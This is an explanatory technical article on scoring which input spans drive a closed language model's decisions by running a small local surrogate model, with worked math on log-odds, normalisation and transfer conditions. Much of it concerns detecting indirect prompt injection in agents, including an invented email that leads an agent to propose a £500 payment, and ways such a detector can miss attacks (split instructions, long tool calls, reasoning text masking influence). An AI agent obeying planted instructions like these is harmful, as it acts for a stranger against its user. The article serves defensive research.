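# Using a small local language model to score which parts of an input drive a larger model's decision

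## Why a closed model's decisions are scored with another model

Input attribution means scoring each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to the output. With a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, a common method is to remove one part of the input and measure how much less likely the output becomes. This requires the model's probabilities. Many of the strongest models are closed, meaning that their owners sell access through an application programming interface (API), which returns text but often not the probabilities. Researchers and developers can instead run a small open model on their own hardware, give it the same input and take the measurement there.

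The larger model, whose decision needs explaining, is called the target model, or often the victim model in security papers. The small open model that produces the scores is called the surrogate model, or proxy. It takes experiments to find out whether the surrogate's scores hold for the target, and the answer matters in practice because such scores may help detect text that hijacks an AI agent.

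### Tokens, probabilities and log-likelihoods

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, an introductory blog post, uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens ("Krusty" becomes "Kr" and "usty"). The model uses those eight tokens to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 200,000 for GPT-5). A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Here, the most likely next token is "No", at about 36%. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

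Researchers usually work with a token's log-probability, the natural logarithm of its probability, which is 0 for a certain token and more negative for less likely ones. In an example from Dong's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (2025), a model labels a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214 (about 98%) and "Positive" has −4.8219 (0.8%). Subtracting the second from the first gives the log-odds, 4.80, so "Neutral" is about 120 times as likely as "Positive". Under softmax, each log-probability is the token's logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, so the log-odds also equal the difference between the two logits. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to compare open models with closed ones, since two log-probabilities are enough to recover the logit difference.

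Many decisions take more than one token to express. The probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the input and the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, called the log-likelihood. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 have log-probabilities of −0.11, −0.69 and −0.51, so the string's log-likelihood is −1.31.

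Anyone who runs a model can compute this figure for any string, even one the model would never produce itself. The software feeds the model the string and records the probability of each token in turn, a procedure called teacher forcing. A surrogate can therefore score the exact words that a different model wrote.

### What it means for part of an input to drive a decision

Suppose someone tells an assistant, in three sentences, that they leave at noon, that heavy rain is forecast, and that their bus stop has no shelter. They ask whether to take an umbrella, and the model answers "Yes" with a probability of 95%. That probability drops to 30% without the sentence about the forecast, 88% without the one about the shelter, and 94% without the one about the departure time. Each sentence's leave-one-out score is the fall in log-probability when it is removed. The scores are 1.15 for the forecast,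 0.08 for the shelter and 0.01 for the departure time, so the forecast drove the answer. A negative score would mean that the sentence had made "Yes" less likely.

The text removed is called a span, and it can be a word, a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document.

A score for what "drove" a decision measures only how the likelihood of one particular output responds to one particular change in the input. Chlenski and colleagues note that this causal effect is not a complete account of the mechanism inside the model. The effect also differs from the reasons a model gives when a user asks for them. Those self-explanations are prose and don't score the input, and *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that they are unstable and vary widely in quality.

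Leave-one-out scoring can underrate spans that carry the same information. If two sentences both forecast rain, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both get a score near zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, address this by averaging a span's effect over many combinations of the other spans. This takes many more runs. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* estimates at least a couple of hundred, while leave-one-out needs one run per span and one for the full input.

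Scoring which parts of an input drive a model's decision is called feature attribution, and it predates chatbots. The field began with questions such as which facts about a house led a model to predict its price, or which words led a classifier to mark a review as negative. A classifier produces a number, so the effect of changing its input can be measured directly, but generated text has to be turned into a number first. Where they have access to log-probabilities, Monteiro Paes and colleagues take the log-probability of the original output and recompute it for each altered input. Leave-one-out is the baseline among the methods they test.

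Also in 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the same reasoning to documents supplied with a question. Their method, ContextCite, removes random subsets of the sources, measures how the probability of the original response changes, and uses those changes to estimate which sources the response depended on.

### What the interfaces reveal

To score a target directly, a developer needs the log-probabilities of the tokens that express the decision. Computing log-odds also requires the log-probability of an alternative token. For a longer decision, the developer also needs a way to submit the recorded output and have it scored given the shortened input.

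OpenAI's interface meets these needs only in part. According to the reference page *Create chat completion*, a developer can request the log-probability of each output token, along with up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The request has no parameter for scoring a supplied string. One parameter accepts text known in advance, but it is meant to speed up the response where the generated tokens match that text.

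This is a serious problem for leave-one-out scoring. Once a span is removed, the model may write something quite different, and the interface then returns log-probabilities for the new text instead of the original. The limit of 20 tokens can also cause missing values, because a removal with a very large effect can push the original token off the list. Chlenski and colleagues used only classification tasks, where the likely tokens form a small and predictable set, and they expected many more missing values in open-ended tasks.

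Support for log-probabilities has also been shrinking. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September without log-probabilities. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop the log-probability parameters whenever reasoning (the working a model generates before its answer) is on. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. They can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but a measurement taken with reasoning off may not describe a decision the model reached with reasoning on. The changelog entry of 17 November for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol does not mention log-probabilities.

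Google also stopped offering log-probabilities in its newer models. Dong's guide presented them as a new feature in July 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the example. In the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer, J_Kvt, asked why they had disappeared. The reply was that Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this was intended. The change seems to have come without much warning. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user whose classifier depended on the feature reported that it had worked until that day.

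Chlenski and colleagues excluded Anthropic's Claude models and the GPT-5 family from their study because these models expose no log-probabilities to users. The claim is a little too sweeping for GPT-5, since developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* did get some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. In one round of tests, though, requests for two or more candidate tokens per position failed on GPT-5.2 and 5.4, and log-odds can't be computed without a second token.

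Open models have none of these limits when they run on the user's own machine, because the user can read every logit and score any string. Some of the limits may return when the user rents an open model from a hosting company. DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities*, for example, describes a service much like OpenAI's interface, which returns the log-probability of each generated token with one to 20 alternatives.

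A closed model's decisions can also be scored without a surrogate. Using only text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed part of the input, had the target model write a new output, and used the similarity between the new and old outputs as the quantity to attribute to parts of the input. In their experiments on summarisation and question answering, some similarity measures gave attributions close to those from the model's own log-probabilities, which is a point in favour of using the target itself. The approach works less well for a short decision. If removing a span lowers the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 60%, "Yes" is still the most likely answer, so a single comparison of outputs will usually show no change.

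Cost is another reason to score with a second model. Each time a span is removed, the target must be called again, and an agent's input may contain dozens of spans. Calls to a self-hosted model are typically cheaper. AttriBoT uses small models as stand-ins for large open models solely to reduce cost.

### Two meanings of "surrogate"

The word "surrogate" already had a meaning in the literature on explaining models. LIME, one of the best-known attribution methods, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model, called a local surrogate, to the results. The surrogate has one coefficient per span of the input, and these coefficients are the attribution scores. In the version that Monteiro Paes and colleagues built, each span is coded as 1 if it is intact and 0 if it has been altered. Their version uses a small multiple of the number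 of spans, such as ten times as many altered copies as spans, while LIME uses thousands of copies by default.

A surrogate model here is a full language model that takes in the same text as the target and has its own vocabulary, training and tendencies. "Local" refers to the machine the model runs on, whereas in LIME it refers to the neighbourhood of a single input, outside which the linear fit may be worthless.

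LIME fits its linear model to the target's own responses, so a poor match shows up as error in the fit. An off-the-shelf language model has not been fitted to the target in this way. It may share only the input and the recorded output with the target, and it will produce a full set of scores even if it matches the target poorly. A researcher can also combine the two approaches by fitting a LIME-style linear model to a surrogate language model's likelihoods, and the scores will then describe the surrogate.

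### Agents and indirect prompt injection

Most of the security interest in these scores concerns agents, which are language models that act through software tools. In OpenAI's interface, the developer tells the model each tool's name, purpose and accepted arguments. When the model outputs a tool call, which consists of a function name and arguments, the developer's application runs the function and adds the result to the conversation as a new message. The model then continues from the longer conversation and may make another call.

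By this stage the input contains text from several authors. The developer wrote the standing instructions and the user wrote the request, but a tool result may contain a web page or an email by a stranger. Each message is labeled with its role, but the label does not stop the model from following an instruction it finds in a tool result. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in material that an agent is likely to open. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never addresses the model directly and only needs to write something it will later read.

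A user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email. If one message contains a line telling any AI assistant to transfer £500 to an account, the agent's next output could be a call to the payment tool. Sending money is a privileged action, meaning one with serious or irreversible effects, and the application can hold the call briefly while it checks what prompted it. Leave-one-out scoring suits that check. If the call stays about as likely without the user's request but becomes very unlikely without the email, the email drove it. CausalArmor, a defence against such attacks, is based on this kind of comparison.

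Legitimate requests can produce scores similar to those of an attack. When a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the payment call depends on a tool result, because the invoice contains the amount and the account number. Removing the invoice makes that call far less likely, so a high score for outside text cannot by itself establish an attack. Detecting an attack also requires the score for the user's request, and both scores must be accurate for the target model. In most deployments that model is closed, and the scores come from a surrogate.

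## How the scores are computed

Scoring starts after the target model has made its decision. The surrogate assigns a likelihood to that decision, first with the whole input and then with each part removed in turn. It doesn't have to make the same decision, or any decision, itself.

### From a recorded decision to a ranked list

The developer first records what the target received and exactly what it produced. For an agent, the input includes the standing instructions, the tool definitions, the user's messages, the agent's own earlier messages and all tool results. Gaps in the record affect the scores. Without the tool definitions, for instance, the surrogate has to score a call to a tool that its input doesn't describe. Not every decision needs scoring. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) scores only privileged actions, and only if the agent has already read outside material.

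Next, the developer splits the input into spans. Kim and colleagues count the user's request as one span and each tool result as another, and they always keep the system prompt and the tool definitions. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024), which studies questions answered from supplied documents, splits the documents into sentences or paragraphs and leaves the question in place. Chlenski and colleagues split the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question. A span that the developer never removes gets no score, so this choice limits what the analysis can find.

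The developer then formats the same input for the surrogate, up to the decision point. For a yes/no question, that point is the first token of the reply. For an agent, it may be the start of a tool call. If the target wrote something before the call, the developer can also give that text to the surrogate.

Running the surrogate once over the input gives its probability for every possible next token. The developer samples no text, so the scores involve almost no randomness. Chlenski and colleagues repeated their measurements on open models five times and got exactly the same results each time.

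After taking the first reading, the developer removes one span, runs the shortened input, takes another reading, and restores the span before removing the next. An input with N spans needs N + 1 runs. No run depends on the result of another, so a server can process them together. Kim and colleagues send a single batch containing the full input, the input without the user's request, and, for each tool result, a copy of the input without that result. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) applied leave-one-out scoring to recorded actions of GPT-4.1 agents. Each action needed about 41 runs, which took roughly 10 to 13 seconds on surrogates with two or three billion parameters. Caching the part that the inputs share reduces the computation.

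The score of a span is the first reading minus the reading without that span:

score(s) = R(x) − R(x without s)

Here x is the full input, s is the span, and R is the reading the developer chose. A positive score means the span made the recorded decision more likely.

Last, the developer sorts the spans by score. The ranking usually carries over between models better than the sizes of the scores do, because models differ in how extreme their probabilities are. On the same set of true/false questions, Chlenski and colleagues saw log-odds beyond 30 in GPT-4.1, while those of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model stayed below 10. A score of 2 would therefore be large for the Llama model but modest for GPT-4.1. Most spans score close to zero, so the developer can usually ignore the lower part of the list. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel use a statistical test for outliers and keep only the spans that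 stand out. In a security check, the developer may need only two entries, the user's request and the highest-scoring piece of outside text.

### Log-odds between two answers

R can be any of three readings. The simplest is the logit at the decision point, or more exactly the difference between two logits. For a yes/no decision:

R(x) = log P(Yes | x) − log P(No | x) = z(Yes) − z(No)

where z is a token's logit. The softmax constant, C, is the same for both tokens and cancels.

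A single logit can't serve as the score because C, the amount added to every token's logit, changes from one input to the next. Suppose that removing a sentence raises the logit of every token, including "Yes", by 2. The probabilities and log-odds stay the same, but a score based on the raw logit of "Yes" would show an effect.

When the answer is nearly certain, removing a span can also change the log-odds a lot while barely changing the log-probability. In the umbrella example, removing the forecast took "Yes" from 95% to 30%. The log-probability fell by 1.15, and if "No" takes the rest of the probability, the log-odds fell by 3.79. If a removal instead lowers "Yes" from 99.9% to 95%, the log-probability falls by only 0.05, but the log-odds fall by 3.96, slightly more than in the first case. Log-odds show how much a span pushed towards one answer, even when other spans had already made that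 answer nearly certain. After an incident, an investigator wants to know whether the outcome would have been less likely without the span, and log-probabilities are closer to measuring that.

With more than two possible answers, the developer can take the log-odds for every pair. Chlenski and colleagues did this for a three-way task (three pairs) and for four-option multiple-choice questions (six pairs). Each span gets a score for each pair, and it may change the log-odds between options A and B but not between C and D.

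This reading suits decisions that come down to one token from a list known in advance, such as approving or refusing a request, labelling a message or choosing between a few tools. A tool call with several arguments doesn't have that form, but the developer can put it into that form. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues add the opening of an assistant message that sets out the recorded action and an alternative as options A and B, and they read the difference between the logits of the two letters. They then swap the letters and average the two readings:

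R(x) = ½ (M₁ + M₂)

where each M is the logit of the recorded action's letter minus the logit of the other letter. The swap guards against a surrogate that favours one letter. If the recorded action wins by 3 as option A and by only 1 as option B, the average is 2, and the preference for "A" drops out.

The alternative can target one aspect of the action. In an example from the same paper, an airline's agent cancels a reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why the agent called the cancellation tool, while the reservation number came from the customer's original request. The alternative used to find the source of the number describes going ahead without committing to that number.

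This seems to help. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues use gradients, which estimate how sensitive the reading is to each input token, so they don't have to remove spans one at a time. When they replaced the likelihood of the whole action with the A/B reading and changed nothing else, the correct source ranked higher with all three surrogates they tried. They score a ranking 1 when the correct source comes first, one half when it comes second, and so on, and the average score rose by 0.09 to 0.13. The A/B reading could also be used with leave-one-out scoring, although the paper doesn't test that. But it changes the surrogate's task from continuing the conversation to choosing between two descriptions, and a span could matter for one task and not the other.

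### The likelihood of a whole action

Many decisions have no short list of alternatives. A payment call contains a tool name, an amount, an account number and perhaps a reference, and the developer can't list every other call the agent might have made. Here the reading is the log-likelihood of the complete recorded output Y, which the surrogate computes by teacher forcing:

R(x) = log P(Y | x) = Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

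Liu, Kandpal and Raffel define their scores this way, and require only that the surrogate respond to the removals as the target would. The subtraction also removes some differences in style between the two models. If the surrogate would have written "500.00" where the target wrote "500", it gives the target's version a low probability in every run, so most of that penalty cancels in the subtraction.

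Longer outputs have more tokens whose probabilities can change, so their scores tend to be larger. Kim and colleagues therefore divide each score by the number of tokens in the output:

normalised score(s) = [log P(Y | x) − log P(Y | x without s)] / |Y|

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to deal with the morning's email. The agent opens a message and then proposes a payment. The developer runs a surrogate on the recorded payment call, which is 12 tokens long.

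| Input given to the surrogate | Log-likelihood of the call | Score of the missing span | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −0.2 | | |
| Without the user's request | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.025 |
| Without the email | −6.2 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

As probabilities, the three readings are 82% with the full input, 61% without the user's request and 0.2% without the email. Removing the email makes the payment about 400 times less likely, so the email drove the payment, at least in the surrogate.

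Normalising divides both scores by 12, so the email's score is still 20 times as large and the order doesn't change. Normalising matters when the developer sets a threshold. Kim and colleagues flag a tool result when its normalised score is higher than the user's score minus a margin, τ. At their default of τ = 0, the length of the output makes no difference, because both scores are divided by the same number.

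At other values of τ, the length of the call can change the outcome. Suppose the developer flags a tool result only if it outscores the user's request by at least 0.1 per token, which corresponds to a τ of −0.1. The email in the example is ahead by 0.475, so the rule flags it. If the call had been 120 tokens long with the same total scores, the email would have been ahead by only 0.0475 and the rule would have missed it. A long message in the payment's reference field could make the call that long. With a positive τ, which Kim and colleagues recommend for high-stakes settings, the rule can flag a harmless action because it is long. Suppose the user's request scores 3 and a tool result scores 1 for a harmless action, and τ is 0.1. If the action is 10 tokens long, the tool result is behind by 0.2 per token and the rule does not flag it. At 100 tokens, the tool result is behind by only 0.02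 and the rule flags it.

Averaging over tokens can also hide which tokens produce the effect. Field names and brackets in a tool call are easy to predict with or without the email, while the account number may be impossible to guess without it. The score for a whole action may therefore depend mostly on a single argument. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the normalised score from its published formula and moved one value that an action needed, such as an account number, from the user's request to a tool result. They attributed 99.7% of the resulting change in score to that value with a Llama surrogate, and 96.4% with a Gemma one.

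The log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, and so is the score, so the developer can total the score separately for different parts of the tool call. A single total for the call would merge two effects: the total for the account number's tokens shows which span supplied the account, and the total for the tool name's tokens shows which span prompted the agent to pay anyone at all.

A fall in likelihood doesn't show what the model would have done instead. Without the email, the agent might have paid someone else, asked the user a question or stopped. Finding out requires generating new outputs or choosing an alternative to score alongside the recorded action.

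### The margin between two reference completions

The developer may have no recorded decision yet, or may care less about the exact words than about which side of a line the model falls on. Tang, Pitis and McIlraith, in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, write two completions in advance, an acceptable one, y⁺, and an unacceptable one, y⁻, and compare their likelihoods:

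M(x) = log P(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| − log P(y⁻ | x) / |y⁻|

In one case, a user asks for the last four digits of a client's social security number. The acceptable completion is a refusal, and the unacceptable one states four digits. A positive M means the model favours the refusal. Normalisation matters more here than for a single recorded action because the two completions differ in length, and without it the longer one would be at a disadvantage.

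Tang and colleagues use this margin to repair prompts. They remove one instruction at a time and subtract in the opposite order from the formula used so far:

change on removal = M(x without s) − M(x)

A positive result therefore means that the prompt is safer without the instruction. They pair this with an add-one-in test, which starts from a minimal prompt x₀ that only states the task and adds one span:

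change on addition = M(x₀ with a) − M(x₀)

The two tests can give different results. In the social security case, an urgency cue was harmful in both tests, and an instruction to protect personal information was protective in both. But an instruction labelled "Conflicts" was mildly protective in the full prompt and harmful when added to the minimal one.

Such disagreements are useful because the tests miss different things. Two sentences that both forecast rain score near zero under leave-one-out, but each would score highly when added alone. If an attacker splits an instruction between two emails, and neither half means anything without the other, adding either email alone would do little. Removing either would stop the attack, so leave-one-out would give both a high score. Kim and colleagues suggest that future work could test spans in groups, which would defend better against an attacker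 who spreads an instruction over many spans.

Tang and colleagues compute the scores on the model whose prompt they want to repair, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, rather than on a surrogate. The calculation needs only likelihoods, so a surrogate could supply them when the target model is closed. The method fits best when someone wants to check a system prompt before release. It would also fit a payment decision, where one completion is the call that pays the intended payee and the other is the same call with a stranger's account.

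The weak point is the choice of completions, because a refusal can take many forms and a span that makes one wording more likely may do little for another. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and propose averaging over several pairs of completions. The add-one-in score may also depend on where the new span is inserted. Tang and colleagues always insert it directly after the opening of the system prompt and leave other positions to later work.

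### Span size

Removing smaller spans locates the cause more precisely but takes more runs. Chlenski and colleagues used the 3,270 validation questions from BoolQ, a set of true/false questions about short passages. Splitting the prompts into sentences gave 27,516 removals, or about eight per question. Splitting them into words gave 476,154, or about 146 per question, and the researchers scored a random sample of 10,000.

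Span size also affects the scores. A paragraph that repeats an instruction three times will score highly as one span, while each of its sentences may score close to zero. This seems uncommon in ordinary question answering. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles, and found a correlation of 0.97 between each paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores. But those articles were not written to manipulate a model, and the result may not hold for attacks, because someone planting an instruction has good reason to repeat it.

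For agents, a natural starting point is to treat each tool result as one span, which keeps the number of runs low. But a single call to an email tool may return twenty messages, only one of them malicious, and the span's score doesn't distinguish that message from the others, or a planted instruction from a genuine invoice in the same email. If a tool result scores high, the developer can split it into smaller spans and score those.

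### Deletion or replacement

Deleting a span is simple but can leave an input unlike anything the model normally receives. For example, deleting the user's request may leave a tool call that nobody asked for directly after the developer's instructions, and deleting a tool result leaves a call with no reply. Chlenski and colleagues warn that removals can push an input away from the kind of text a model was trained on, with unintended side effects. The fall in likelihood then reflects both the missing information and how unusual the input has become.

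Some deletions are easy to misread. On BoolQ, removing the question moved models away from the answers they had given, but this is little help in identifying which evidence in the passage they used.

A placeholder such as "[content removed]" keeps the conversation's structure, but the added text could make a model more cautious. The developer could instead replace the email with a harmless one of similar length. The payment call would then follow a complete and ordinary-looking conversation, but its score would depend partly on the substitute, so averaging over several substitutes would be sensible. If the same span scores highest under both deletion and replacement, the finding doesn't depend on which method the developer used.

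### Chat templates and answer tokens

A conversation reaches a language model as one string, with special markers showing where each message starts and who wrote it. This layout, called a chat template, differs between model families. Chlenski and colleagues use each model's own template and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the last position of the prompt, where the reply would begin. With the wrong template, or without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the surrogate may process that position as part of the user's message. In that case, the probabilities would have little to do with the decision.

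Templates also complicate tool calls, because the surrogate may have been trained on a different format from the target's. If the developer keeps the target's format, the surrogate will assign low probability to the punctuation and field names, though much of this effect cancels in the subtraction. Translating the call into the surrogate's format avoids the problem, but then the scored string is no longer exactly what the target wrote.

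Even a one-word answer can take several forms. "True", "true" and "TRUE" are different tokens, and a leading space makes a different token again. Chlenski and colleagues combine three capitalisations with three kinds of prefix, which gives nine variants each for "true" and "false". They add up the probabilities on each side before taking logarithms:

R(x) = log Σ P(variants of "true") − log Σ P(variants of "false")

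Suppose, for example, that a model gives 50% to "True", 30% to "true", 15% to "False" and 5% to "false". The pooled log-odds are 1.39. Removing a span changes "True" to 30% and "true" to 50%, and leaves the other two unchanged. The pooled log-odds are still 1.39, but the log-odds of "True" against "False" drop from 1.20 to 0.69. Using only the capitalised tokens would therefore give the span a score of 0.51, even though removing it only changed the capitalisation of the answer. The risk may be small in practice, since Chlenski and colleagues found that pooled and single-variant readings were highly correlated on BoolQ.

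The developer should also check the total probability of the listed answers. The BoolQ prompts included an instruction to respond only with "true" or "false". Without that instruction, the surrogate may be more likely to begin with "The" or "Based". The log-odds can still be computed, but they compare two answers that the surrogate would probably not give.

Answers longer than one token can start with the same token. Tools named send_money and send_email may both start with "send", in which case the first token can't distinguish a payment from a message. The developer can feed the surrogate the shared part and read the probabilities at the first token that differs, or score the full names. How a name splits into tokens depends on the surrogate's vocabulary, so the developer needs to check the split for each surrogate. If the first tokens differ, scoring only those is enough. For a task with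 the answers "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", Chlenski and colleagues read the probabilities of "ent", "neutral" and "contr".

### The target's written reasoning

Agents often write out some reasoning before they call a tool, and keeping that text in the surrogate's input can greatly change the scores. In the invented payment example, suppose the agent first wrote that the email asks for £500 to be sent to a particular account number, and that the agent will now make the transfer. If this reasoning stays in the input, it still supplies the amount and account number after the developer removes the email. The log-likelihood of the call might then fall only from −0.2 to −0.4. The email's score would be 0.2 instead of 6.0, and the attack would look like something the user wanted.

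Kim and colleagues avoid this by scoring the reasoning together with the tool call. Without the email, the sentence about the £500 becomes very unlikely, so the email gets a high score. However, the score now covers everything the agent wrote, and if the agent reasoned at length, the payment may account for only a small part of it. Normalisation then spreads the effect over many more tokens.

The developer can also leave the reasoning out and score the call alone. This limits the score to the action, but the surrogate may then assign the call a low probability even with the full input, especially if the agent worked out the amount in its reasoning. For detecting an attack, either option seems safer than keeping the reasoning in the input without scoring it, because that can hide the influence the developer is looking for.

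Messages from earlier turns raise the same difficulty. In a customer-service record from Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, a tool result at step 12 gave the agent a ZIP code, 77242. The agent used it at step 17 to update an order, and later to change the customer's address. Removing step 12 to test whether the ZIP code in the address change came from there could have very little effect, because step 17 still contains the code. Kim and colleagues blank out the agent's earlier reasoning only in response to a flagged span, so the scoring runs on a history that still contains that reasoning.

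## What must be true for the scores to carry over

A surrogate's scores describe the surrogate itself, but Chlenski and colleagues give a condition under which the scores also describe the target model. The condition concerns how the two models represent an input internally and how each turns that representation into an answer.

### The linear condition

Just before it produces a token, a language model holds a list of numbers computed from the whole input, called the final representation, z. The model also stores a fixed list of the same length for every token t, written u(t). To get a token's logit, it multiplies the matching entries of z and u(t) and adds up the products, an operation called the dot product. For a yes/no decision, the log-odds are therefore

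ℓ = z · u(Yes) − z · u(No) = z · v, where v = u(Yes) − u(No)

The list v is the answer direction. A change in z affects the log-odds only if it has some component along v.

The condition has two parts. First, a single matrix A must turn the surrogate's representation of any input into roughly the target's. Second, the same matrix must connect the two answer directions, up to a constant c. With S for the surrogate and T for the target:

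z_T ≈ A z_S and Aᵀ v_T ≈ c v_S

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. It follows that

ℓ_T = z_T · v_T ≈ (A z_S) · v_T = z_S · (Aᵀ v_T) ≈ c (z_S · v_S) = c ℓ_S

The same steps apply to the input without a span. Subtracting one result from the other gives

score_T(s) ≈ c × score_S(s)

The matrix need not be square, so the two representations can have different lengths, as those of small and large models usually do. A fixed offset also doesn't change the scores. If the target leans towards "Yes" by the same extra amount on every input, that amount appears in both readings and cancels out.

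The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because two models can have proportional scores on one question even if no matrix connects their representations. A poor correlation between two models' log-odds does rule out a close match of this kind, so Chlenski and colleagues measure agreement by squared correlation. However, squaring hides the sign of c, so a surrogate whose scores were the exact reverse of the target's would have a squared correlation of 1. A developer should therefore check the plain correlation too.

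### Ranks, thresholds and margins

If the constant c is positive, the signs and the ranking of the scores carry over. Suppose three spans score 2, 0.5 and −0.2 on the surrogate, and c is 3. The target's scores are then 6, 1.5 and −0.6. An absolute threshold does not carry over. A rule that flags any span scoring above 5 flags nothing on the surrogate and one span on the target. Because c is specific to one pair of models and one pair of answers, a threshold tuned for one surrogate may be wrong for another.

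A test of whether one span outscores another survives the rescaling, since multiplying both scores by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. This is the form of the rule that Kim and colleagues use at their default margin of τ = 0. With any other margin, the target's test

score_T(tool result) > score_T(user's request) − τ

becomes, in the surrogate's units,

score_S(tool result) > score_S(user's request) − τ/c

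Suppose the user's request scores 1.0 on the surrogate, the tool result scores 0.8, and τ is 0.5. The rule flags the tool result because 0.8 is more than 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. If c is 3, the target's scores are 3.0 and 2.4, and the same rule would not flag anything because 2.4 is less than 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. A developer who can read the target's log-odds on some inputs can estimate c and correct the margin. Otherwise, the developer has to set the margin by trial on known attacks and repeat the work for each new surrogate.

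These conclusions are only as accurate as the approximations behind them. When two spans have nearly equal scores, a small error in either can reverse their order.

### Why the argument does not cover whole strings

The derivation works because log-odds are a linear function of z. It would fail for a single log-probability, because the softmax constant depends nonlinearly on the logits of the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and removing a span lowers the surrogate's log-odds from 4 to 2. With c = 2, the target's log-odds fall from 8 to 4. The target's log-odds score is then twice the surrogate's, but its log-probability score is only about a sixth as large (0.018 against 0.109), because the target's initial probability was so close to 1.

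When the decision is a string, even the ranking can change. In the invented example below, a tool call has two tokens, each with one alternative, and the target's log-odds are exactly three times the surrogate's.

| Input | Surrogate: log-odds of the two tokens | Surrogate: score of the missing span | Target: log-odds of the two tokens | Target: score of the missing span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 and 4 | | 12 and 12 | |
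| Without the user's request | −1 and 4 | 1.30 | −3 and 12 | 3.05 |
| Without the email | 0 and 0 | 1.35 | 0 and 0 | 1.39 |

On the surrogate, the email narrowly outscores the user's request, which would trigger the rule at τ = 0. On the target, the request scores well above the email. The linear condition therefore only loosely supports a defence that compares the log-likelihoods of whole tool calls. Kim and colleagues justify their surrogate by citing AttriBoT's measurements instead, and their bound on the probability of a successful attack has no term for surrogate error. The linear argument does apply to the earlier A/B reading of an action, because that reading is a difference between two logits.

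### Models with similar probabilities

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where the linear condition holds exactly. Its theorem covers models that compute logits as dot products. If two such models give every token the same probability on every input, and one model's representations and token lists use all the available dimensions, then a matrix A connects the two models as described above, with c = 1. This is little help by itself, because models with identical outputs have identical scores anyway.

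Real models are at best close, and the theorem does not extend to models that are close in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this divergence can be as small as one likes while the representations stay far from any linear relation. Their proof constructs two models that are almost certain of the same answer to every input but arrange the unlikely answers differently around it. As both models become more certain, the divergence shrinks towards zero and the representations stay as they were.

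Log-odds can differ widely where probabilities barely do. For example, 99% and 99.99% correspond to log-odds of 4.6 and 9.2. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that closeness in logits limits how far two models' representations can be from a linear relation. They also derived a limit from KL divergence, but it is too loose to use because it multiplies the divergence by 4(ln p)²/p, where p is a lower limit on the probability that either model gives any token. In a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, p can be at most 1/200,000, so the multiplier is at least about 120 million. Both theorems also assume that the two models have the same number of tokens and representations of the same length, which is seldom true of a small surrogate and a large target.

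If two models' log-odds differ by at most 0.5 on the full input and at most 0.5 on the shortened one, their scores differ by at most 1. A developer comparing models should therefore compare log-odds instead of probabilities, on both full and shortened inputs.

### The size and alignment of a change

Removing a span changes the representation by some amount Δz, and the score is the dot product of that change with the answer direction. Chlenski and colleagues split it into three factors:

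score(s) = Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos θ

The first factor, ‖Δz‖, is the size of the internal change. The second, ‖v‖, is the length of the answer direction, which is fixed for a given model and pair of answers. The third is the alignment between the change and the answer direction, which ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

Deleting a sentence can change two models' representations by the same amount but affect their answers differently. Suppose v has length 2 in both models and the deletion changes each representation by 10. If the alignment is 0.3 in the target, the sentence scores 2 × 10 × 0.3 = 6. If the alignment is −0.1 in the surrogate, the sentence scores −2 there, and the surrogate ranks it among the spans that counted against the decision. Chlenski and colleagues found that most alignments were close to zero and the highest were around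 0.4, so most of what a deletion changes inside a model doesn't affect the answer.

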